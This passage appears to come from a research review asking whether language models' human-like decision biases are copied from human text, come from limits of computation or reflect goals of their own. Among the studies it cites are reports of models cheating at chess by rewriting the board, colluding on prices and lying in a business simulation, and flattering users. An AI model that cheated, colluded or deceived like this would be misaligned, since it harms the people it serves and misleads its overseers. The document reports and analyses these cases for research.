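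Bini and colleagues tested how changing a model's character affects its economic biases. They added one sentence to the prompt asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who follows expected utility theory. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and by 3.3 points on questions about beliefs, though the second result was only weakly significant. When the sentence described an ordinary retail investor instead, the share fell by 3.9 points on preferences and did not change significantly on beliefs.

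These effects are small, since human-like answers were often the majority on the preference questions. If the biases came entirely from the Assistant's character, and one sentence could replace that character, most of the biases should have disappeared. But one sentence may leave much of the character in place, so the result doesn't prove that the system is at its limit.

On three questions about risk, Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, which did not reduce the biases either. When they added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and an instruction to avoid those mistakes, rational answers fell by about 29 points and human-like answers rose by about 20. Lack of information is a poor explanation, because the prompt described the errors to avoid. The result looks more like the copying from reports in the prompt that Yechiam and Tarabeih found.

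*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) compared models with people who took the same test. A chatbot gave each of 1,648 participants one of six decision problems after either an easy or a demanding conversation. Models then stood in for the participants under three prompts. One said only that the model was a participant in a study, another asked it to answer as naturally as a human would in everyday life, and the last told it to act as a human who is "highly susceptible to cognitive biases".

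The table shows how strongly the biasing feature affected people and GPT-4.1 after the easy conversation. The measure, Cohen's h, compares the shares p and q of participants who choose an option in two versions of a problem:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p) − 2 × arcsin(√q)

Shares of 60% and 50% give an h of about 0.20, and the largest possible value is about 3.14.

| Decision problem | People | GPT-4.1, minimal role | GPT-4.1, told to be biased |
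|---|---|---|---|
| Framing of a risky choice | 0.21 | 1.77 | 0.69 |
| Framing of a restaurant's distance | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| Framing of a travel choice | 0.23 | 2.22 | 0.35 |
| Status quo in a budget | 0.78 | 1.50 | 2.78 |
| Status quo in an investment | 0.08 | 0.15 | 2.77 |
| Status quo in a job offer | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.19 |

An instruction to be biased weakened two of the framing effects, bringing them closer to the human level. But it produced a very large bias in the investment problem, where neither people nor GPT-4.1 in its minimal role had shown a significant one. One possible reason for the difference is that a status quo option is easy to recognise and choose, whereas a framing effect appears only when answers to two versions of a problem differ, and the model sees one version at a time.

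People showed a significant bias in six of the twelve combinations of problem and conversation. GPT-4.1 matched people on whether a bias appeared in nine of the twelve with the minimal role, and in seven when told to be biased. A program that always showed a bias would have matched in six. The model's effect sizes also call for caution because Pilli and Nallur set the temperature to 0, which can exaggerate a slight preference.

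The experiments show that models can portray biased people, sometimes with more bias than real people have. Like Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments, they leave open where a model's biases come from when the prompt doesn't call for them.

### Where the agency might lie

If a model's choices do serve a goal, the goal might belong to the Assistant or to something behind it. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views and are unsure which is right.

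The view at one end of the range treats the system as an operating system that runs a simulation containing the Assistant and has no goals of its own. On this view, any goals belong to the Assistant, just as a person's goals belong to the person and not to the laws of physics.

The "shoggoth", named after a monster in horror fiction, is at the other end. On this view, the system has its own goals, which may be quite alien, and it portrays the Assistant to serve those goals. It could in principle stop doing so.

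On the "router" view, which lies between the two, the system develops a simple mechanism during post-training for choosing which character to portray, and this mechanism can serve a goal that none of the characters has. Marks and colleagues imagine a system with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the system to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray Alice as a liar, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Both would mislead the user, though Bob would be telling the truth as he knows it.

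A switch like this could also explain the 45% acceptance rate in the coin bet. Suppose the system portrays a bold character, who always accepts, in 45% of runs and a cautious one, who always refuses, in the other 55%. The loss weight of 1.28 fitted to that rate would then describe neither character.

Offering two similar bets in one conversation might reveal the switch. A single character who answered each bet independently, with a 45% chance of accepting, would accept one and refuse the other in about half of all conversations. With the switch, the two answers would always match. But models' answers are often consistent with what they have already written, so matching answers would not prove that there were two characters.

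In a test relevant to these views, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. The Assistant would calculate the probability of rolling a total of seven with two dice if the coin landed heads, and write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

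They then made 50 versions from five tasks that Claude prefers and five that it dislikes. Each pair appeared twice, once with the preferred task on heads and once with it on tails, so a general bias toward "heads" could not explain the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the preferred outcome a much higher probability, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

In a person, we would call this wishful thinking. The base model gave even odds, so Claude probably didn't copy the habit from human text or misunderstand coins. Post-training is the likely cause. The model was writing the user's words at the time, so the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to have written. This is a problem for the view that a post-trained model only predicts what each speaker would say.

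The test does not show whose preference it was. The system itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may leak into every character the system portrays. Or the system may have learned to continue stories in ways that turn out well for the Assistant.

A trained reluctance to write anything that leads towards harm could also explain the skewed prediction in the published coin-flip example, where the disliked task is dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when it had to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax, even outside a conversation. Repeating the coin flip with two harmless tasks, one of which Claude finds dull, would help to distinguish this reluctance from a preference. Even then, a skewed prediction would be weaker evidence of a goal than steps taken to get the preferred task.

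Other observations are evidence against the shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the words as part of a computer file and continued the file. We might expect a system with strong goals of its own to pursue them outside conversations too, but Marks and colleagues usually see no sign of this.

### What heavier reinforcement learning might change

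The persona selection model is most plausible when post-training teaches a system little that is new, because the system then has to rely on characters it has already learned. But reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch. Programs have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without learning from human games, and so without any human character to portray.

Marks and colleagues expect that a large increase in post-training would give systems more opportunity to develop agency of this kind. Developers did increase it substantially in 2025, but the researchers' impression, not based on measurement, is that the theory did not become less useful. In a shorter summary, *Persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that the theory describes an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that it will remain a good account.

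Critics have offered a reason to expect it to fail. In the discussion below *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong about artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), one contributor considers a model whose reasoning varies in quality between attempts and whose training rewards the best ones. The parts of the model that predict human writing well will be most active in attempts that resemble human reasoning. Once the best attempts go beyond anything people write, rewarding them strengthens other parts of the model, and the human-like parts lose influence.

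Another contributor replies that this training mainly improves skill at the task, along with some human traits such as focus, and still rewards the model for pursuing whatever goal the user sets. Neither side offers an experiment to support its view.

If the critic is right, human-like biases should become rarer in heavily trained models, at least where those biases reduce reward. Pilli and Nallur's results offer a little support. With the minimal role, the newer GPT-5 matched the presence or absence of a human bias in only four of twelve cases, compared with nine for GPT-4.1. When told to be biased, GPT-5 matched eight and GPT-4.1 matched seven. GPT-5 could apparently still portray a biased person but was less likely to do so by default. The two models differ in much more than their reinforcement learning, so this comparison can't identify the cause.

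### Does a portrayed goal count as a goal?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to read goals into role-play at all. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, examine studies of "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. They compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. The performance reveals little about the actor's desires and doesn't predict what the actor will do outside the play.

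Summerfield and colleagues also warn against treating mistakes as intentions. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which they accept as good evidence of cheating. But the study's definition of a "hack" also included unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, and such moves may simply be bad ones. A refused bet may likewise be a mistake rather than an intentional choice.

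Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more open to the idea that language models have goals. In their view, having beliefs and desires requires internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act on them. They argue that language models have the representations, but find the evidence about dispositions inconclusive. The most serious difficulty is that a small change in a prompt can completely alter a model's behaviour.

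Each conversation with a language model might create a separate agent with its own goals, or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the varied behaviour. Suppose a model refuses a coin bet when a user calls it gambling but accepts when the user calls it an investment. If each conversation has its own agent, one agent dislikes losses and the other does not. If the model aims to please the user, neither choice reveals an attitude to losses.

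On some philosophical accounts, a system has a desire if attributing that desire to it best explains what it does. A portrayed goal could then count as a desire if it guides action steadily enough. Even if it didn't count, it would have some of the same effects. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximize a business's profit. It agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. In a real market, customers would pay the higher prices whether the aim belonged to the system or only to the Assistant.

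The comparison with an actor is also weaker for a chatbot than for a base model. An actor drops the role when the play ends, but a chatbot plays the Assistant in nearly every conversation. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion makes a similar point. The distinction between a system and its characters matters a great deal when the system will play any character, and less as one character becomes stable.

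Much therefore depends on how steady the portrayed goal is. Summerfield and colleagues' objection is strongest against conclusions drawn from a single contrived story. It would be weaker if the Assistant avoided losses in many kinds of bet, however the user described them, and gave up winnings in long tasks to do so. Anyone who let that Assistant manage their money would have a loss-averse manager, even if it had learned its caution from characters in human text.

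The source of the goal would still matter to a developer who wanted to change it. If the caution belongs to the Assistant character, training that character to be bolder might remove it. But if the system pursues the same aim behind every character, that training might only hide the aim.

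## What tests separate a copied bias from a limit of the system?

Different causes of a bias should produce different results when an experimenter changes one thing at a time. If a model anchors because it has too little computation, giving it more should weaken the anchoring. If it anchors because the Assistant character would, having it play a different character should change the answer. The table gives a rough prediction for each explanation.

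| What changes | Simulated bias | Own limitation | Own preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More thinking time | Stays about the same | Shrinks | Stays, with more consistent answers |
| Larger model | Moves closer to the human level | Shrinks | No clear prediction |
| Higher stakes | Changes as people's choices would | Stays, unless the model also thinks for longer | Becomes clearer, because random errors matter less |
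| Different persona | Changes to suit the persona | Stays | Stays |
| Less familiar wording | Weakens, because there is less to copy | Stays or grows | Stays |
| Different training text | Follows the text | Stays, if the design and task are the same | Stays, unless the text changes the goal |

All of these predictions have exceptions. For example, more thinking will not fix a limitation caused by a faulty learned procedure. A model that portrays a careful statistician may reason for longer, which could also ease a limitation.

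### Thinking time

Psychologists often attribute anchoring and framing to fast, intuitive judgement, which slower deliberation can override. Reasoning models seem to offer a direct test of this, because a user can ask for more or less reasoning before an answer.

Kraishan ran such a test on seven models, using 30 decision problems, five for each of six biases. Kraishan compared reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba with versions that answered without reasoning, and capped the reasoning at 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. The experiment took 12,350 model calls.

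More reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. Ignoring the direction of the bias, the reasoning models scored 0.031 higher on average than their counterparts (95% interval −0.010 to +0.074). No model's bias reliably shrank as it used more reasoning tokens, and the scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 moved slightly further from the human direction.

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
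| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |

Anchoring was the only bias in the human direction. Its average was 1.89 times the standard deviation of the individual scores (d = 1.89), so the effect was consistent, though it amounts to only about 1.6 steps on an eleven-option scale. Framing, confirmation, loss aversion and escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing project because of what one has already spent on it) had negative averages in all seven models, and availability had a negative average in six.

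Five problems per bias is a small sample. Ten runs of the same problem measure a model's answer to it more precisely, but they don't show how the model would answer other problems. After a correction for testing six biases, only the anchoring and framing results were statistically significant.

The models also did much less reasoning than the ceilings allowed. GPT-5.1 used an average of 116 to 118 tokens at all three ceilings above zero, because the service that relayed the requests turned each ceiling into the same effort setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged between 437 and 620. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model ignored the ceilings and used more than 1,000 tokens on average even when asked for none, so Kraishan had to compare them with related models that have different parameters. The results therefore cover short reasoning reasonably well, but not the long reasoning that current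 models can do.

Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, which did slightly better than extra reasoning. Anchoring fell on all five anchoring problems, by 0.015 on average, but with so few problems this could still be chance (p = 0.057).

Thinking time has a clearer effect on problems with a correct answer. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tested models on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B solved 25% of the puzzles at low reasoning effort, 51% at medium and 72% at high.

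The model's errors also changed with effort. For each wrong answer, LeGris and colleagues looked for small edits to a correct program for the puzzle that would make the program produce that answer. The edited programs roughly indicate the rule the solver may have followed. At low effort, they were 29% shorter than control programs that gave the right answer, and at high effort they were 19% shorter. The model apparently used simpler rules when it had less computation, as one would expect from a limitation.

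Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, found something similar in probability problems. They tested eight pairs of recent models, with one reasoning and one non-reasoning model in each pair. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook exercises and 59% on 20 problems designed to mislead intuition. Reasoning made a modest difference on the textbook exercises and a much larger one on the misleading problems.

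Kraishan may have found no such benefit because of the type of question. A model can calculate and check the answer to a probability problem, but no calculation determines what percentage of a marketing budget a manager should spend on social media. Extra reasoning about the budget has no correct answer to reach, and may only justify a number near the anchor.

Kraishan's result is therefore evidence against the idea that the bias comes from a shortage of computation that a few hundred tokens would fix. The bias could still come from a faulty procedure, just as a student who has learned the wrong formula won't do better with an extra hour. A fall in bias would be ambiguous too, because a model that reasons for longer also has more chance to recognise a famous experiment and recall the accepted answer.

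### Biases that run backwards

The negative scores fit neither copying from people nor a simple lack of computation. Biases copied from people's behaviour should produce positive scores. Errors from a lack of computation should vary, but models from four companies erred in the same direction. A limitation they all share could produce that agreement, but it would have to reverse the framing effect and leave anchoring in the human direction.

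One hypothesis is that models over-correct for biases because their training text includes many textbooks, articles and blog posts that warn readers about framing and escalation. Suppose a model learns to answer like someone who follows these warnings. When a prompt describes an option in terms of losses, the model leans away from the choice people typically make. When the prompt describes the same option in terms of gains, it may lean the other way. Its answers would then differ between the two versions, but in the opposite direction to people's. The model would still be copying, but from advice about behaviour rather than from the behaviour itself.

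Kraishan tentatively suggests that training for "rational" answers pushed the models past neutral, which would place the cause in post-training. The two ideas are compatible, and a result from Itzhak and colleagues supports Kraishan's by showing that post-training can create a reversed bias. The base version of OLMo-7B scored 0.00 on the certainty effect, and its original post-trained version scored −0.13.

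There is also evidence against over-correction. If a model over-corrects because it recognises a famous trap, the reversal should appear on famous problems. Anchoring is as famous as framing, yet it stayed in the human direction. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. In a well-known framing problem, describing the outcomes as losses raised Jev's probability for the risky option by 34 percentage points, the same direction as in people. In an edited version, the same change lowered it by 11 points, so the reversal appeared only in the edited version. This framing result comes from only one model and one pair of scenarios.

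The largest reversal, in loss aversion, may not be a bias. Kraishan points out that a chooser who cared only about average winnings would also get a negative score on these problems. If so, the two versions of each problem are not equivalent for such a chooser, and the score partly measures how accurately the chooser calculates average winnings.

Researchers could test the over-correction hypothesis by removing writing about cognitive biases from a model's training text and leaving everything else in place. If the hypothesis is right, the reversed scores should move towards zero.

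### Model size

A larger model usually imitates its training text better, so a bias that grows with model size could be copied from that text. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. The larger models of the time were generally less truthful on these questions. The researchers called the models' false answers imitative falsehoods.

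Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues gave OpenAI's models puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) reports that the smallest models in Hagendorff's study mostly gave odd answers that were neither correct nor tempting, larger ones mostly gave the tempting answer, and GPT-4 was overwhelmingly correct.

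This rise and fall shows why a size trend is hard to interpret. The middle-sized models may have been better at copying people, or they may have been the first to understand the question well enough to be misled by it. Two results a year or two apart would look like copying if they came from the rising part of the curve, and like a limitation that eases if they came from the falling part.

The 2023 paper *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* also found both trends. The largest of Google's PaLM 2 models gave answers slightly closer to people's than the smaller models did. But the models reasoned correctly on some arguments where people do very poorly. The researchers suggest that training on computer code may have helped.

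Bini and colleagues found a similar split in two financial tasks. Smaller versions of three models overestimated how long a random series of numbers would stay away from its average, as people do, while the larger versions' forecasts were closer to the truth. But when deciding how much to invest in a stock, the larger versions were more influenced by eye-catching movements in its price chart. Bini and colleagues classify this influence as a preference. A size trend alone is not enough evidence for that label, because an investor can be swayed by a vivid chart while wanting only a good return.

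The share of a model's mistakes that are human-like can also rise while its total number of mistakes stays the same. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, tested this with problems like this one: Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? It does not, because Sally could also have a king in the second case, but about 60% of people say it does.

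According to the theory behind the study, people treat the first statement as a question with two possible answers. They take Sally's king as a hint for one answer and drop the other too early. Richardson and colleagues used software based on this theory to generate 383 problems that should produce this error, then set them in invented situations such as an alchemist's laboratory. They gave the problems to 38 models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

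Models that users rated more highly did not give more correct answers (r = 0.004), but a larger share of their wrong answers matched the predictions of a theory of human errors (r = 0.36). This would be expected if better models imitate people more closely, and it is hard to explain with a limitation that eases as models improve. The evidence is modest because user ratings accounted for only about 13% of the variation in that share between models, and because Richardson and colleagues compared the models with the theory, not with people's answers to the same 383 problems.

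Comparisons between commercial models don't isolate the effect of size, because a newer model usually has different training text and post-training and does more reasoning, as well as having more parameters. Comparisons within one family of open models, such as the Qwen2.5 series that Knipper and colleagues tested, remove some of these differences.

### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

When Avena and colleagues repeated classic psychology tests on the latest commercial models, the models no longer made the errors that earlier studies had reported. The models may have become better at reasoning, or they may have seen the tests and their solutions many times. Testing them on new problems with the same structure can help distinguish between these explanations.

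Imperatrice and colleagues used two versions of one problem to ask Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. The second can't be more likely, because everyone it describes also fits the first description. Jev was right in all 500 responses to the famous version and wrong in all 500 responses to an edited version.

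They then wrote 30 more versions. Jev was wrong in 54% of its responses, but it was always right on eleven versions and always wrong on nine. In two versions, its accuracy went from 0% to 100% when they swapped the order of the answers. If Jev were applying the rule with occasional errors, it should have made a few on most versions. The all-or-nothing pattern suggests that its answer depended on the wording, so its success on the original is weak evidence that it can apply the rule.

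Avena and colleagues disguised several well-known probability puzzles and found that accuracy fell by more than 20% on average. They also changed the Monty Hall problem so that its usual solution became wrong. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant should switch to the remaining door.

In the changed version, the other two doors hide sheep, and the contestant wants one of these, a "golden" one that the host can't tell from the other. The host opens a door with a sheep behind it, and it is the ordinary one. One time in three, the contestant's first choice hides the golden sheep, and the host is then certain to reveal the ordinary one. One time in three, it hides the car, and the host then reveals the ordinary sheep only half the time. The probability that the contestant already has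 the golden sheep is therefore

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3

and the contestant should stay. Several models nevertheless answered "switch".

The models seem to have copied the correct solution to the original problem, which suggests that familiar text can cause errors as well as hide them. They don't seem to have copied a human bias, because in the original problem many people want to stay, and that instinct would have been right here.

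A famous experiment can also prompt a model to reproduce the published human result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) compares textbook versions of psychology experiments with versions that have the same structure but invented content. For example, in Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, about a third of participants agreed with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer. If a model conforms only in the textbook version, it has probably learned the published result. The effects tested in the paper did not follow a single pattern, and one grew stronger with the invented content.

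Anchoring seems to occur even when the problem is unfamiliar. Imperatrice and colleagues told Jev the sum of two dice before asking it to sentence a shoplifter. A sum of 9 led to a sentence 0.3 months longer than a sum of 3 did. In the original experiment with legal professionals, the same sums produced a difference of 2.5 months.

Disguising a problem changes more than its familiarity, which weakens this test. The new version may be longer, stranger or harder to follow, so a drop in accuracy could reflect the added difficulty. Disguises can also fail, and Avena and colleagues noticed that stronger models sometimes recognised the original problem.

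### Do models and people make the same mistakes?

If a model copies human errors, its wrong answers should be the ones that people give. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested seven models from 2023 on twelve classic reasoning problems, ten times each, and separated typical human errors from other errors. Typical human errors made up 37% of Claude 2's wrong answers, 33% of GPT-3.5's, 22% of GPT-4's and none of the largest Llama 2 model's. Most of the other errors were illogical in ways that human errors usually are not, and some answers contradicted correct reasoning the model had just written.

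Newer models resemble people more closely on some tasks. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and models on everyday questions about cause and effect in which changing one word changes the correct answer. These changes led both into similar mistakes. In 15 of 22 combinations of topic and prompt format, Google's Gemma-4-12B agreed with individual participants as closely as participants agreed with one another.

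LeGris and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of people's and models' errors, using 6,261 different wrong answers that people had given to ARC puzzles. Small edits to a correct program reproduced 49% of people's incorrect attempts and 51% to 63% of the models'. In both groups, the wrong rules tended to be simpler than the right ones, and many fitted some of the examples but not all. The most common mistake in both groups was to use the right operation but choose its target by the wrong feature, for example by recolouring the object furthest to the right when the rule called for the least common one.

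However, wrong rules that added arithmetic, such as doubling a number, were two to three times as common in models as in people, while people more often skipped a single drawing or colouring step. Puzzle difficulty also correlated more strongly between models (0.49 to 0.82) than between models and people (0.30 to 0.34).

Most of the similarities in this study are unlikely to come from copying. The training text may well contain ARC puzzles and their solutions, but it probably contains few of the wrong grids that people draw. LeGris and colleagues suggest that both people and models satisfice, meaning they accept a simple rule once it explains enough of the examples. GPT-OSS-120B simplified less at higher effort, which supports this view.

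If a model makes errors that people do not make, it can't have copied them from people's behaviour. Errors that people also make are ambiguous, because the model may have copied them or run into the same difficulty. To tell these apart, researchers need problems where copying human text would lead to a different wrong answer than limited computation would.

### Stakes, personas and training text

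Yechiam and Tarabeih found that models copied other people's preferences less when doing so meant giving up more, but their experiments changed the value of one option relative to another. To vary only the stakes, an experimenter could multiply both amounts in the coin bet by 1,000, so that it wins $6,000 or loses $5,000. If the model's random errors stay the same size, it should accept almost every time if it maximises dollars, and refuse almost every time if it weights losses 1.28 times as heavily as gains.

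A model that imitates people would also refuse more often, since few people would risk $5,000 on a coin flip. The test could rule out random error as the main cause, but it would not separate a copied bias from a preference. The dollars are also imaginary, so a stronger version would make the model's success at a task it is carrying out depend on the bet.

The earlier results from Pilli and Nallur and from Bini and colleagues show that giving a model a persona in the prompt can change a bias without necessarily removing it. A conversation can also change a bias. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) tested whether a model picks up a bias from the user. They gave decision problems covering nine biases to eight models from 2024. The problems came either first in the conversation, after a neutral message from the user, or after a message in which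 the user showed one of the nine biases.

The neutral message alone made seven of the eight models more biased, by between 0.02 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were usually slightly less biased after the biased message than after the neutral one. Whether the user's bias matched the one under test made no difference. These models did not simply mirror the user, which counts against the simplest form of copying. Because any added text can change a bias score, a fair persona test needs a control prompt of similar length that does not assign a relevant character.

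Changing the training text is the most direct way to test whether a bias was copied, but it is expensive, so researchers have so far mostly done it with small models such as Arithmetic-GPT.

### Looking inside the model

A researcher with access to a model's internal activity can look for the bias there. Huang, Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B in *CogBias* (2026). They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they endorsed a mental shortcut. For instance, they wrote in one prompt that the first items in a list may deserve closer attention, and in the other that an item's position is no guide to its quality.

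At each of the model's 80 layers, researchers recorded the list of numbers that represents the prompt at that point. A simple classifier, called a linear probe, was trained to identify from these numbers which kind of prompt the model had been given, and it was right 97.8% of the time. A flat boundary therefore separates nearly all prompts of one kind from those of the other, and a single direction leads from one side to the other.

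Huang and colleagues calculated such a direction, v, by subtracting the average representation of one kind of prompt from that of the other. While the model answered new questions, they shifted its internal state h against that direction:

h′ = h − α × v

The number α sets the strength of the shift. At the best settings, this reduced the models' bias scores by 26% to 32%.

The probe distinguishes prompts that recommend a shortcut from prompts that warn against it. A model could represent that difference perfectly without ever using the shortcut, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses it. An earlier version of the probe was right more than 99% of the time, but Huang and colleagues found that it was only detecting whether the prompt contained an extra instruction. They designed the matched prompts to fix this.

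Random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better, which weakens the evidence from the shift. A direction for one family of biases worked almost as well on the others. Shifting a model in almost any direction may disrupt whatever produces its usual answer, including abilities unrelated to bias. In Qwen, the shift against biases of judgement lowered performance on other tests by 19 percentage points.

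Even a direction in the model's internal activity that controlled one bias and nothing else would show where the bias is represented, but not what causes it. Any cause has to work through that activity, so a copied habit, a faulty procedure and an aversion to losses could each appear as such a direction, and removing it would change the answers in each case.

Other internal evidence could help identify the cause. If a probe could read the correct answer from the model's internal state just before the model gave a biased one, the model would have had enough computation to find it. If the direction for a bias matched the direction for portraying an ordinary person, that would suggest the model was simulating a person. Researchers could also check whether the direction already exists in the base model, which would help show when in training the bias arose.

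### Combining the tests

No single test is decisive, but an observer can combine several with Bayes' rule. Suppose a model refuses a favourable coin bet more often than a money-maximiser would, and the observer at first considers three explanations equally likely: a simulated bias, a limitation and a preference. The observer then finds that the excess refusals stay the same when the model thinks for longer, and disappear when it plays a professional gambler.

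The table gives an illustrative probability of each result under each explanation. No experiment has measured these probabilities. The calculation also assumes that, once the cause is known, the result of one test doesn't change the probability of the other's result. The final column is the product of the two probabilities divided by the total, 0.84.

| Explanation | Unchanged by more thinking | Disappears under another persona | Product | Probability after both tests |
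|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated bias | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 67% |
| Own limitation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 5% |
| Own preference | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 29% |

(The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.) After the first test alone, the probabilities would be 41%, 12% and 47%. The thinking-time test provides most of the evidence against a limitation, but it barely separates a simulated bias from a preference, which the persona test does.

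The answer depends heavily on what counts as the system's own preference. The 0.3 is based on the assumption that this preference usually persists whichever character the model plays. If the preference belonged only to the Assistant, it would disappear under another persona about as often as a simulated bias would. Raising the 0.3 to 0.8 to reflect this changes the final probabilities to 45%, 3% and 52%.

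These probabilities also depend on the assumption of independence. If the simulated biases that survive longer thinking are mostly ones that post-training has strongly reinforced, a new persona might remove them only 40% of the time. The probability of a simulated bias would then fall from 67% to 50%, and the probability of a preference would rise to 43%.

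## How can the influence of human text be separated out when inferring goals?

When an observer infers goals from a model's choices, a habit copied from human text can look like a goal. The observer can allow for this by changing the baseline from ideal choices to people's choices on the same task, the predictions of a formula that psychologists have fitted to people, or the base model's choices.

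### Comparing the model with people

Suppose 40% of people accept the coin bet that wins $6 or loses $5. A model that accepts it in 45% of runs then looks slightly bolder than people, although an ideal chooser who cared only about dollars would always accept.

When Cheung and colleagues compared assistants with people in this way, the assistants were also more altruistic in problems about cooperation, such as whether to donate money or help a competitor. Dolan reports that training for helpfulness could be the cause. The assistants could also be copying human text, because people may write more generously than they answer in a survey.

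Models and people given identical wording may not be doing the same task. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, researchers gave ChatGPT and Anthropic's Sonnet the same dilemmas, options and rating scales as people. The models sometimes refused to choose, saying that an AI has no moral preferences, and the researchers then asked them again. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' judgements changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements don't hold up. Some of the apparent difference between models and people may therefore come from the answer format.

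The choice of people to compare a model with also matters. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared many models with a nationally representative sample and found that more capable models differed more from it. If more capable models were simply better at copying people, they should have differed less. But the sample was not drawn from the people who wrote the training text, and more capable models usually also have different post-training.

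People's choices are also not a neutral standard. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that a human bias can be an adaptation to circumstances and that its usefulness varies with context. People's choices can also reflect their goals. If people and a model both refuse the bet because they dislike losses, subtracting the human refusal rate removes a real preference. It would also remove a limitation that people and models share.

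### Fitting a formula for human choices

A cognitive model is a formula for how people reach a decision, with adjustable weights for the things they care about. An observer can fit the same formula to a language model and compare the weights.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, did this for polite speech. In one of their scenarios, someone who has baked a cake asks an expert how it tasted. The prompt gives the expert's real opinion, from one to five stars, and the language model chooses the expert's reply from eight options, such as "not amazing". According to the cognitive model, the probability of reply u given opinion s is

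P(u | s) ∝ exp(α × (w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × image))

Information measures how well the listener could work out the true rating from the reply. Kindness is the rating the listener would infer on average. Image measures how clearly the reply conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. That balance, φ, runs from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information). α is the speaker's sensitivity, like β in the noisily rational formula.

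A simpler speaker, who just weights information by φ and kindness by 1 − φ, shows how replies reveal the weights. Suppose that a listener who hears "terrible" gives one star a probability of 80% and expects 1.2 stars on average. After "not amazing", the figures are 30% and 2.3 stars. For a one-star cake, the advantage of saying "terrible" is

φ × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.3) − (1 − φ) × (2.3 − 1.2)

If these are the only two replies and α is 4, a speaker with φ = 0.7 says "terrible" 81% of the time, and one with φ = 0.36 says it 20% of the time. An observer who knows α can infer φ from the replies.

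In an earlier study, people had a φ of 0.49 when told to be informative, 0.37 when told to be kind and 0.36 when told to be both. Similar instructions moved the language models' φ much further. When told to make someone feel good, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI projected kindness but gave little weight to information or the listener's feelings. Murthy and colleagues suggest that this pattern is a sign of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

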